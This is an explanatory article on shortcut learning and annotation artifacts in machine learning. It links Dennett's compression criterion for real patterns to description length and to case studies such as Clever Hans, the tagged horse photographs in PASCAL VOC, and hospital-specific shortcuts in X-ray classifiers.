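# Shortcuts and Annotation Artifacts: Patterns That Hold in a Dataset but Not in the World

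## What makes a pattern real, and what are shortcuts and artifacts?

In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule that works on a system's training data, and on test data from the same source, but fails when conditions change. A program that recognises cows by the grass around them uses a shortcut. Shortcuts often rest on annotation artifacts, which are regularities that people put into a dataset by how they wrote or labelled its items. The regularity behind a shortcut exists in the data, where anyone can count it and a computer can use it to compress the data, even though engineers usually treat the shortcut as a mistake.

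A well-known philosophical account of patterns also begins with storage space. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, asked whether beliefs exist. People predict one another with great success by attributing beliefs and desires, and philosophers disagreed about whether that success requires beliefs to be things in the head. Dennett replied that beliefs are patterns discernible in behaviour, and that such patterns can be real. He therefore needed a test for real patterns, which he worked out on an example far simpler than human behaviour.

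### Six frames of dots

Dennett printed six small rectangular frames, labelled A to F, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program made all six. In every row it printed ten black dots, then ten white, then ten black, and so on, which produced five black bars side by side. Dennett called this pattern "bar code". The program also added random noise. Bedau and Humphreys (2008), whose anthology *Emergence* reprints Dennett's essay, give the noise ratios for A to F as 25, 10, 25, 1, 33 and 50 per cent. The bars are almost perfect at 1 per cent and invisible at 50 per cent, where each dot is as likely to be wrong as right.

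Suppose someone must send a frame to a distant receiver, who has to rebuild it exactly. The sender can always list the dots one by one. This list, called the bit map, takes one bit per dot, or 900 bits, and works for any frame, even one without any order. A shorter message works for frame D: ten rows of ninety, ten black followed by ten white and so on, except for dots 57, 88 and a few others. By Dennett's criterion, a pattern exists in some data, and is real, if the data have a description more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Dennett based this criterion on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, under which a series is random when no description of it is shorter than the series itself.

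How much a frame saves depends on its noise. If each dot has probability p of being wrong, an efficient code for the exceptions needs about 900 × H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a single dot's error. For Dennett's frames the formula gives these figures:

| Frame | Noise | Bits for the exceptions | Bit map |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 73 | 900 |
| B | 10% | 422 | 900 |
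| A and C | 25% | 730 | 900 |
| E | 33% | 823 | 900 |
| F | 50% | 900 | 900 |

Describing the bars adds a few dozen bits to each row, so F's description is slightly longer than its bit map, as Dennett said it would be. His method of listing the exceptions by dot number is inefficient. Each number between 1 and 900 takes ten bits, so listing the ninety or so errors in frame B would take about 900 bits, as many as the bit map itself. B still meets the criterion, because the criterion requires only that a shorter description exist.

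Sender and receiver could cheat by agreeing beforehand that the letter "A" stands for frame A, then transmitting one letter without counting the length of the codebook that defines it. Dennett disallows this because a description has to belong to a general system, and a system with a name for every possible 900-dot frame needs names up to 900 bits long.

Dennett also asks the reader to think of a frame as "a window on an indefinitely larger world of further data". The compression test needs only the 900 dots in the frame, but betting on the next datum involves the data beyond it. Suppose Jones and Brown bet on the same series. Jones relies on the bar code pattern and expects a high rate of error. Brown has found further periodicity in what Jones treats as noise, so Brown uses a more complicated pattern and expects an error rate of only 5 per cent. Both do better than chance and get rich,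 as long as they set their odds by the errors they expect. Brown may call Jones's pattern an illusion, but Jones can reply that betting on an illusion would have led to bankruptcy. Jones may even earn more, because a simpler rule leaves time for more bets. Dennett concludes that one set of data can contain two real patterns, and that the choice between them depends on practical matters such as the danger of an error and the effort of calculating. Astrology fails the betting test because people have made money from its elaborate system of patterns only by selling them.

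In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, McAllister (2026) distinguishes two criteria for whether a pattern is real, economy of description and projectability. A pattern is projectable when it supports better-than-chance predictions about cases not yet observed. In the dot frames, a pattern that meets one criterion almost always meets the other, because the same program generates the next row of dots with the same amount of noise.

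### Shortest programs and two-part codes

"A more efficient description" is vague until we choose a language for descriptions. The most general choice is a programming language. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001 throughout, and a single line of code can print it. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and with overwhelming probability the shortest program that prints it must contain the whole sequence. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s but is otherwise irregular. It can be compressed to a fixed fraction of its length, about 72 per cent by the entropy formula.

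The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence and then halts. This length depends on the programming language, but Kolmogorov, Chaitin and Solomonoff each proved that for any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of the shortest programs differ by no more than a fixed number of bits, however long the sequence. For short sequences, that number can be large compared with the complexity itself. A more serious limit is that no program can find the shortest program for every sequence, so Kolmogorov complexity defines an ideal description without providing a general way to find it.

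Statisticians work with restricted codes instead, and the simplest is the two-part code. The sender first describes a hypothesis H, then describes the data D given H, essentially by listing where H is wrong. In "Bar code, except for dots 57, 88 and so on", "bar code" is the hypothesis and the rest lists its errors. The best hypothesis is the one that minimizes L(H) + L(D|H), where L is length in bits.

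Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, compares models of the 16-bit string 0110111001101110. For simplicity, he counts one bit per error and nothing for the instruction "repeat". The model "01, eight times" takes 2 bits and makes 10 errors, for a total of 12 bits. The model "01101111, twice" takes 8 bits and makes 2 errors, for a total of 10. Copying the string takes 16. The second model has the lowest total of these three, but "01101110, twice" reproduces the string without error in 8 bits. A two-part code ranks only the hypotheses somebody has thought of, and a better one may be missing.

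Counting the bits needed to state the hypothesis discourages overfitting, which means fitting accidents in the data. A polynomial of degree n − 1 can pass through any n points. It leaves no errors to list, but its coefficients take many bits to write down and, as Grünwald notes, it typically predicts new points from the same source very badly. A simpler curve with small errors gives a smaller total. A one-line rule that holds through most of a dataset also takes few bits to state, so it adds little to the total, whatever the reason it holds.

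### Prediction as compression

Modern learning systems usually make predictions rather than send messages, and training adjusts them to reduce a penalty. The usual penalty is log loss, which is −log₂ q bits when the system gave probability q to what then happened. Frame B shows how this relates to codes. Suppose a predictor gives 90 per cent probability to the colour that bar code prescribes for each dot. Its loss is 0.15 bits for each of the 810 dots where bar code is right and 3.32 bits for each of the 90 where it is wrong. The total is 422 bits, the same figure as in the table.

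Arithmetic coding explains this agreement, because it turns any predictor into a compressor. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into one piece per possible symbol, each as wide as the probability the predictor gives that symbol. It keeps the piece for the symbol that actually occurs and divides that piece in the same way for the next one. The width of the final interval equals the probability P that the predictor gave to the entire sequence. The message is a number inside that interval, which takes about −log₂ P bits to specify. The receiver decodes it by running the same predictor and reversing the steps. Since −log₂ P is the sum of the log losses along the way, training a language model to minimise log loss also trains it to shorten a code for its training data.

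The receiver still needs the predictor, so a strict two-part account includes the predictor's size. Delétang and colleagues used Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, to compress the first gigabyte of an English Wikipedia file to 8.9 per cent of its size. The standard program gzip compresses it to 32.3 per cent. Including the parameters, at two bytes each, raises the Llama 2 figure to 1,409 per cent. A model of that size reduces the total only when there is far more than one gigabyte of text to compress.

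Another code, the prequential code, avoids sending the parameters. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a protocol between Alice, who has the labels for a set of inputs, and Bob, who has only the inputs. Both start with the same untrained network and the same training procedure. Alice encodes a first block of labels using the network's initial predictions. Bob decodes them, both train on that block, and Alice encodes the next block using the improved network. This amounts to Dennett's betting test scored in bits, because the network has to predict each label before training on it. The regret is the length of this code minus the length the fully trained network would need to encode the same labels. On two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Yang and colleagues found that regret tracked the networks' generalisation error with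 correlations above 0.9. Compression and prediction therefore go together for new items from the same source.

### Cows on grass

Suppose a dataset consists of 1,000 photographs and their labels, 500 "cow" and 500 "no cow". The target population is what the dataset is meant to represent, such as all the pictures in which a farmer or a driver might want to find a cow. The core feature is the one the task is meant to be about, here the shape of the animal. Suppose also that grass appears in 480 of the cow pictures and only 50 of the others, so that grass and the label correlate in the dataset. Machine-learning researchers call such a correlation spurious, because grass does not make anything a cow and the link can disappear wherever cows stand on something else.

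A rule that answers "cow" whenever there is grass is right for 930 of the 1,000 pictures. The rule also compresses the labels. Listing them one by one takes 1,000 bits, while a receiver who has the pictures and the rule needs about 366 bits to correct the 70 errors. The link between grass and "cow" is therefore a real pattern in these data by Dennett's compression criterion.

Engineers usually check a learned rule with a held-out test, using items set aside at random before training. Those items come from the same collection, so grass tends to appear with cows there too, and the rule again scores about 93 per cent. A distribution shift is a difference between the statistics of the training data and those of the cases a model is later used on. If the next 200 pictures show a hundred cows on beaches and a hundred empty meadows, the grass rule is wrong every time. A code based on the old 93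 per cent accuracy then needs 767 bits for the 200 labels, almost four times as many as the verbatim list. The rule is a shortcut because it succeeds on the held-out test and fails after the shift.

Real codes can also make data longer in this way. A small network that Delétang and colleagues trained only on Wikipedia text compressed Wikipedia to 17 per cent of its original size but expanded patches of photographs to 216 per cent of theirs. Llama 2 compressed the same patches to 53 per cent, so the effect depends on the model.

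The correlation between grass and cows in the example so far is real, because cows do graze. An annotation artifact, by contrast, is a pattern introduced by the labelling. Suppose the annotators work quickly from thumbnails and label any brown shape in a meadow as a cow, including bales of hay. Part of the correlation between grass and the label "cow" then comes from their mistakes. A model that reproduces these mistakes will score higher on a held-out test, because the same people labelled the test pictures.

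Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, report that image classifiers fail to recognize cows at the beach, and that one labelled a green hillside without any animals as a herd of grazing sheep. In a small experiment, they also trained a simple network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task, based on the object's shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or the location. The network did very well on held-out pictures, but its accuracy fell to that of random guessing when the researchers moved the objects to other places, so it had learned location. Nothing in the training pictures showed that shape was the intended rule, and no number of held-out pictures from the same generator could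 have revealed that the network was using location instead. Which rule a network learns depends partly on its design and partly on simplicity bias, the tendency to fit simple rules first.

### A window on what?

Dennett adjusted the noise in his frames himself, so he knew how each one was made, but he did not let that knowledge decide whether a frame contained a pattern. The program behind frame F drew bars like the others, but no description of F improves on the bit map, and he was unwilling to speak of a pattern that nobody could in principle discern. Later in the essay he prints frames made by a different process, which scatters black dots thickly around five centres, with no edges, and then applies a contrast enhancer that produces sharp edges. Dennett calls these "artifact" edges. The result looks much like bar code. He writes that even with good evidence about which process was at work,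 it can be rational to ignore the difference and describe both kinds of frame as bar code.

This tolerance matters little for dots on a page. The philosopher Tyler Millhouse, interviewed in the University of Arizona College of Information Science's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), explains that information theory supplies criteria for patterns in data and that Dennett adapts them to patterns in the world. This is safe when the data are a representative sample and new data are collected in the same way. But the contents of a photo collection depend on the choices of photographers, websites and annotators, so it may overstate how often cows stand on grass, or how often grass has cows on it. The pattern still compresses the data and predicts held-out items just as well. Because the criterion applies to the data, it is an open question what a pattern found in a biased sample is a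 pattern of.

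## How can a pattern compress a dataset and fail in the world?

Suppose a company collects 1,000 photographs, half of which show a horse, to train software to recognise horses. One photographer, who prints a name tag in the corner of every picture, supplied most of the horse pictures, so the tag appears on 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the others. This example is invented, but a well-known image collection did contain horse pictures with a tag like this.

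| | Horse | No horse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| No tag | 50 | 450 | 500 |

As in the cow example, a sender has to transmit 1,000 labels to a receiver who already has the photographs, and listing them one by one costs 1 bit each. With the tag, the receiver can do better. The probability of a horse is 450/500 = 0.9 when the tag is present and 50/500 = 0.1 when it is absent. By the log-loss formula, a label that follows the tag costs −log₂ 0.9 = 0.152 bits and an exception costs −log₂ 0.1 = 3.322 bits. The average is the conditional entropy of the label Y given the tag T:

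H(Y|T) = −Σ p(t, y) log₂ p(y|t) = 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits

The sum runs over the four cells of the table, and p(t, y) is the share of the pictures in each cell. The 1,000 labels now take 469 bits, 531 fewer than before. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) explains that no code can save more on average than the mutual information between inputs and labels. For a code that uses only the tag, this limit is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits per label.

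The sender must also transmit the rule. It takes one bit to specify whether a tag indicates a horse or the absence of one, and ten bits to give the number of exceptions, which leaves a saving of about 520 bits. If the receiver has no program for finding tags, the sender must transmit that too. A 5,000-bit program would outweigh the saving on 1,000 pictures. But the sender transmits the program only once and saves about 0.53 bits on every label, so the rule would start to reduce the total message length after about 9,400 pictures.

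Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *Rissanen Data Analysis*, use the same accounting to study datasets. They count a feature as helpful if the labels take fewer bits when the sender and receiver both have it. They tested this on computer-generated questions, such as whether a picture contains more cubes than spheres, and the code became shorter when they supplied the number of each. The photographer's tag would also count as helpful. This is correct, since the method measures a property of the dataset, but it doesn't show how well the rule will work on other photographs.

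### The same rule on other photographs

Suppose the company now uses its software on pictures from many photographers. Half still show horses, but the tag is no more common on horse pictures than on others. The software still uses the probabilities q that it learned from the collection, while the pictures follow new frequencies p′. The average cost of a label is then the cross-entropy:

H(p′, q) = −Σ p′(t, y) log₂ q(y|t) = 0.5 × 0.152 + 0.5 × 3.322 = 1.737 bits

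The rule is now right for half the pictures, regardless of how many carry a tag. Encoding a thousand labels with it takes 1,737 bits, 737 more than listing them one by one.

The encoding is 1,268 bits longer than it was for the original collection. The old saving of 531 bits has disappeared because the tag no longer carries information about horses. The other 737 bits come from overconfidence, since the software assigns 90 per cent probability to outcomes that occur half the time. Statisticians call this excess the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Someone who discovered that the tag had become useless could remove the excess by resetting both probabilities to one half, but could not recover the 531 bits.

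In general, if the rule is right for a share a of the pictures, a label costs 3.322 − 3.170a bits:

| Where the rule is used | Share right | Bits for 1,000 labels | Compared with listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original collection | 90% | 469 | saves 531 |
| Tag a weaker sign of horses | 75% | 944 | saves 56 |
| Tag weaker still | 60% | 1,420 | loses 420 |
| Tag and horse independent | 50% | 1,737 | loses 737 |
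| Tag mostly on pictures without horses | 10% | 3,005 | loses 2,005 |

The code is as long as the plain list when the rule is right for about 73 per cent of the pictures. At 60 per cent, the rule is still more accurate than a coin toss but the code is longer than the list, so the code can fail even when some correlation remains.

*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) derives similar thresholds for a simple classifier. In the paper's noisy setting, the classifier switches to the shortcut when the shortcut's average correlation with the label in training exceeds a threshold γ. The switch does harm only if that correlation is below γ in the test data, and it produces more errors than guessing only if the correlation there is negative. The same trained classifier can work on one new dataset and fail on another.

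Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, call the extra code length an "exception tax". They argue that it grows roughly linearly as shortcuts reverse, and that compressing data from varied environments therefore favours features that remain predictive everywhere. In the horse example, each additional percentage point of failures adds about 0.032 bits per label. But exceptions add code length only if they are in the data the learner has to compress, and the company's collection contains no pictures from places where the rule fails.

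### Chance, collection and population

A pattern can also mislead because the dataset is small. Suppose someone has ten labelled photographs and 1,000 yes-or-no features unrelated to horses, such as whether the file name contains a 7. Each feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten labels, so about one of them probably will. Using this chance pattern saves ten bits on the labels, but saying which of the 1,000 features to use takes about ten bits, so the message gets no shorter. A learner that relies on the feature has overfitted, and will get only about five labels right on ten more photographs from the same source.

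The tag, by contrast, is a collection pattern, a stable result of how somebody gathered the pictures. If it were unrelated to the labels in the collection, the probability that it would match at least 900 of 1,000 would be no more than 2⁻⁵³¹, or less than one in 10¹⁵⁹. The 531 in the exponent is the number of bits saved on the labels, so a large saving is itself evidence against luck. With 10,000 pictures in the same proportions, that number would be 5,310. The rule would get about 180 of 200 held-out pictures right.

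Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a network to identify which of three large collections a photograph came from, using a million training images from each. Random guessing would be correct 33.3 per cent of the time, and the network was correct on 84.7 per cent of held-out images. A tiny network with 7,000 parameters still reached 72.4 per cent. Training on more images improved the held-out score, as one would expect if the collections really differ.

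As a control, Liu and He drew several "pseudo-datasets" at random from a single collection, so they differed only by chance. A network could then succeed in training only by memorising individual images, which became harder as more images were added. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) repeated this control with images reduced to outlines or to boxes around objects, and the networks scored 33 per cent on held-out images, the same as guessing.

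Theory also explains why more data make a collection pattern look safer. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, restate a standard guarantee. Suppose a learner chooses the shortest rule that fits n training examples without error, and that this rule takes k bits. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new examples from the same distribution is at most

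(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

If the tag marked every horse picture and no others, and the rule took 20 bits, then 1,000 pictures would guarantee an error rate below 1.9 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. With 100,000 pictures the limit would be below 0.02 per cent. The formula does not cover pictures from another source, where two rules with the same guarantee can disagree completely. Yang, Li and colleagues call this difference "invisible to the IID bound". They define a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the intended rule on all the training data and has a shorter description.

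The best code for this collection uses the tag at any sample size, even if the horse's shape is a good guide to the label. Suppose a rule based on shape is right for 95 per cent of the pictures, and its errors are independent of those of the tag rule. Encoding each label then takes 0.286 bits with shape alone and 0.171 bits with shape and tag together. More pictures only make the estimate of the tag's usefulness more precise, so they would not lead a learner to drop the tag in favour of shape.

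Opinion researchers face the same problem. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands* compares two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India in 2021 with official figures. The larger survey had a median sample of 25,000 but did not sample people at random from the population, and its error averaged 37 per cent. A designed survey with a median sample of 2,700 had an average error of 14 per cent. Simple random samples of those sizes would have margins of error of at most about 0.6 and 1.9 percentage points, so the larger survey would have looked more precise even though it was less accurate.

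A population pattern, such as the outline of a horse, holds in the target population. Which patterns qualify depends on the target. If the company only wanted to sort more pictures from the same sources in the same mix, the tag would be a population pattern too. A pattern can also hold in the population but be stronger in the collection, as the link between cows and grass may be.

A pattern can hold across a population without being causal. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) point out that statisticians call any non-causal correlation spurious, whether it comes from chance or from a common cause. One of their examples is a chance correlation between the phase of the moon and air pollution, which disappears in a new sample. Another is the correlation between tides and the brightness of the night, which both depend on the moon. Changing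 the tide would not brighten the night, but brightness still predicts tides fairly well.

### Held-out and out-of-distribution tests

The standard account of shortcut learning classifies rules by the tests they pass. In the 2020 formulation by Geirhos and colleagues, a held-out test is "i.i.d.", short for independent and identically distributed, because the same process generates and selects the training and test items. An out-of-distribution test, or "o.o.d." test, uses items that differ systematically from the training data. Their categories roughly match the three types of pattern:

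| The rule relies on | Training data | Held-out test | Out-of-distribution test | Term used in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chance pattern | succeeds | fails | fails | overfitting feature |
| A collection pattern | succeeds | succeeds | fails | shortcut feature |
| A population pattern | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | intended feature |

The last row fits least well because "intended" refers to what people want from the system. Someone studying tides might reject a rule for predicting them from the brightness of the night, even though the rule works wherever the moon affects both tides and brightness.

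Geirhos and colleagues retell an anecdote about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, although rats see colour poorly. The rats were smelling the paint, and their success disappeared when the experimenters controlled for odour. More trials in the same maze would have seemed to confirm that they were using colour. An out-of-distribution test therefore has to change the cue that the shortcut relies on. Photographs of horses on beaches would not expose the tag rule if the same photographer had taken them, because they would carry the same tag.

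Yang, Li and colleagues tested small language models on nested arithmetic expressions. One model received all the written working so far, while the other received only the subproblem it was solving. Both answered at least 99.6 per cent of held-out problems correctly within the training range of lengths. When the working was one and a half to two times as long as the training limit, the model that received only the subproblem still scored 99.6 per cent, but the one that received everything fell to 14.2 per cent. The full working contains extra cues, such as an earlier value that happens to equal the answer in the training problems.

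It can be hard to tell whether two collections have the same distribution. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard image collection, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set. With 10,000 images, sampling error could explain only about one point, so they attributed most of the drop to a difference between the distributions. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a statistical bias in how the replication had matched the quality of the images. After they corrected for it, about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

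*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examines a collection of news articles in which all 21,417 genuine articles came from the news agency Reuters and the 23,481 fake ones came from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The word "Reuters" appears in 99.2 per cent of the genuine articles and 0.04 per cent of the fake ones. By the conditional-entropy formula, knowing whether an article contains the word reduces the average number of bits needed to encode its label from almost 1 to about 0.035.

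Verma then deleted the name, the topic labels and the duplicate articles. A simple word-based classifier's F1 score on held-out articles fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814 (1 is perfect), because Reuters' house style runs through the whole text. On LIAR, a separate collection of short political statements, all three of Verma's classifiers ranked true and false items little better than chance. The change from full articles to short statements may explain part of that failure.

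A test on unseen topics within the news collection avoids this complication. The F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.81 on these topics, but recovered to 0.94 once Verma restored the original proportion of fake articles. Most of that drop therefore resembles the 737-bit penalty in the horse example, which can be removed by updating the probabilities. The classifier also became worse at ranking fake articles above genuine ones. Its average precision fell by 5.2 points, which changing the threshold could not fix. DistilBERT, a larger pretrained language model, had a higher F1 score than the simple classifier on held-out articles (0.9993), but its average precision fell by 12.9 points on the new topics.

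## What did classifiers learn in the Clever Hans cases?

Machine-learning researchers call a model a "Clever Hans" when it gives the right answers for the wrong reasons. The name comes from a horse in Berlin whose owner, the schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten, taught him to answer questions by tapping a hoof. Hans seemed able to add, read, spell, track dates and recognise musical notes. In 1904 a commission of thirteen people found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst explained how Hans did it in *Clever Hans*, first published in 1907.

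### The horse

Pfungst first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. In one series he showed Hans cards with numbers on them. Hans tapped the right number in 8 per cent of 49 tests when nobody present could see the card, and in 98 per cent of 42 tests when the questioner knew the number. For addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered one number to the horse, so that neither knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, and 29 of 31 once the two men had told each other their numbers.

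Pfungst then varied whether Hans could see the questioner. The horse wore large blinders while the questioner set a problem from out of his sight, then stepped into view and set the same problem again. Hans was right in 89 per cent of the 56 tests in which he saw the questioner, and in 6 per cent of the 35 in which he certainly did not. Smaller blinders, which von Osten preferred, had given a less clear result. In 39 of 108 tests nobody could tell whether Hans had peered over the edge, and he answered 72 per cent of those correctly. Von Osten counted those 39 as tests in which Hans could not see the questioner. Counted that way, Hans was right in about half of the tests without sight, which would suggest that he did not need to see the questioner.

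The signal was a movement of the questioner's head. After asking a question, the questioner bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. Von Osten did not know he was doing this. Pfungst confirmed the explanation by making the movements on purpose. Bending forward started the tapping in 29 of 30 tests, whether or not he had asked a question. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but stayed bent until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14. Hans's off-by-one errors, which spectators took for slips in counting, came from jerks that were slightly early or late.

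Hans had therefore learned to read an informative signal that had nothing to do with arithmetic. As long as the questioner knew the answer, the head movement indicated the right number almost perfectly, and an observer who noticed it could have written down the answers without doing any sums. By the bit calculation used for the photographer's tag, the movement would have compressed the answers very well. The signal was reliable because questioners usually knew the answers to their own questions and made much the same movement as one another. As with the rats that smelled the paint in their maze, more trials would only have strengthened the wrong conclusion, even with other questioners.

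Von Osten's own controls misled him. He believed the horse could hear questions he spoke only inwardly. In 20 tests in which he thought he had blocked the sound, 95 per cent of the answers were wrong, and in 28 tests in which some sound could get through, all were right. Pfungst repeated both kinds of test and got correct answers even when the horse supposedly could not hear. He attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion. Blocking the sound could not settle the matter because the tester was still giving the horse the visual cue.

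### A tag on the horse pictures

The horse pictures with a photographer's tag have a real counterpart in PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs labelled with twenty kinds of object. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on this dataset. One used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small patches of an image for a linear classifier. The other was a deep neural network first trained on the much larger ImageNet. Their average precision on horses was almost the same, at 80.45 per cent for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60 per cent for the neural network.

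The researchers then computed relevance maps, which divide a model's score for "horse" among the pixels of a picture. The method passes the score backwards through the model, dividing it at each step among the inputs that contributed to it, so that the pixels' shares add up to the original score. For the neural network, the pixels with the largest shares lay on the horse and rider. For the Fisher vector classifier, they often lay in the lower left corner, on a line of text naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed it when the collection became a benchmark.

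Editing the pictures confirmed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, as the maps had suggested. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture, this classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse".

The tag appeared on only one picture in five, so it cannot account for the whole score. Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted the relevance maps into clusters and found four strategies for recognising horses. One relied on the horse and rider, one on tags in upright pictures, one on tags in wide pictures, and one on the wooden hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping. The same classifier recognised boats mainly by the water beneath them, and it labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". Outside the collection,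 boats still appear with water and horses with hurdles, at least sometimes, whereas the tag came with photographs from a particular supplier.

The neural network also used a shortcut, which the researchers had missed when they looked through the maps by eye. The network needed square inputs, so they had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at the border. Around an aeroplane, this usually produced a smooth blue band that was not in the original photograph, and the network used the band as evidence for "aeroplane". Changing the padding method strongly affected its output.

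### Recognising the hospital

X-rays also contain traces of where they were taken. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2 per cent of the NIH images and 1.0 per cent of the Indiana images. The researchers trained a neural network on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH, and kept the Indiana images as an external test set.

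The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The network's AUC was 0.931 on held-out images from the two training hospitals combined and 0.815 on images from Indiana. It was only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, so the network did better on the mixture than on either part.

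Mount Sinai supplied 91 per cent of the pneumonia cases, and NIH supplied 80 per cent of the other images. If each pneumonia image is paired with each of the others, a rule that uses only the hospital therefore ranks about 73 per cent of the pairs correctly and ties on another 25 per cent, where both images come from the same hospital. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested such a rule and got 0.861.

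A network could easily follow this rule, because the image shows which hospital it came from. The researchers trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. It used the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right, but it did not need them. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough for the network to identify NIH with at least 95 per cent confidence.

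To find out whether the difference in pneumonia rates was what made networks use the hospital, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5 per cent and changed only how the cases were divided:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
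| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on held-out images and the larger the gap between those scores and their scores in Indiana. When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, there was almost no gap. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, and most of the figures could be off by about 0.09 in either direction. Pooling data had some benefit, since the network trained on the original pooled data scored higher in Indiana than networks trained on NIH alone (0.725) or Mount Sinai alone (0.756), although its score of 0.931 on held-out images was a misleading guide to how it would do at a new hospital.

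The hospital helped predict the pneumonia label because most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too ill to go to the radiology department, and because the labelling there counted possible pneumonia more liberally. Some such patterns would also hold at other hospitals. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A network that relies on the tube might do well at every hospital, because doctors insert the tube after making the diagnosis, but miss untreated patients who have just arrived in an emergency department.

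### COVID-19 and two separate sources

In 2020 several groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a dataset of this type with 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from NIH. Their networks did very well on held-out images from the same dataset, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

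Relevance maps and a second technique, in which a network altered negative images until they resembled positive ones, pointed to several differences between the sources, including the left-right markers, the image edges and the position of the shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues checked these by editing images by hand. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million and divided those for the positive image by about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving the shoulders to the top of a negative image, where they tended to be in the positive collection, also raised the odds. The images altered by the network also showed changes in the lungs, so the networks had some access to real signs of disease.

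The researchers trained new networks on the Valencia images, with negatives from one hospital and positives collected later from several hospitals. Performance on outside data dropped by a similar amount, though they had expected less trouble with both groups of images coming from one region. A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, found differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early public dataset that computer scientists had assembled. It did not find them in three datasets that medical professionals had curated, including the collection that had supplied the Valencia positives. Joining two collections can therefore create a shortcut that neither has alone.

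Testing at outside hospitals did not expose every shortcut. The networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals, and some differences in how patients stood appeared in both datasets. These cues may account for part of the networks' remaining performance in the outside test. The shortcuts were also hard to remove. Janizek explained in a news item from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that techniques for weakening an unwanted association fail when the association is perfect, because the data contain no cases whose disease status differs from what their source predicts.

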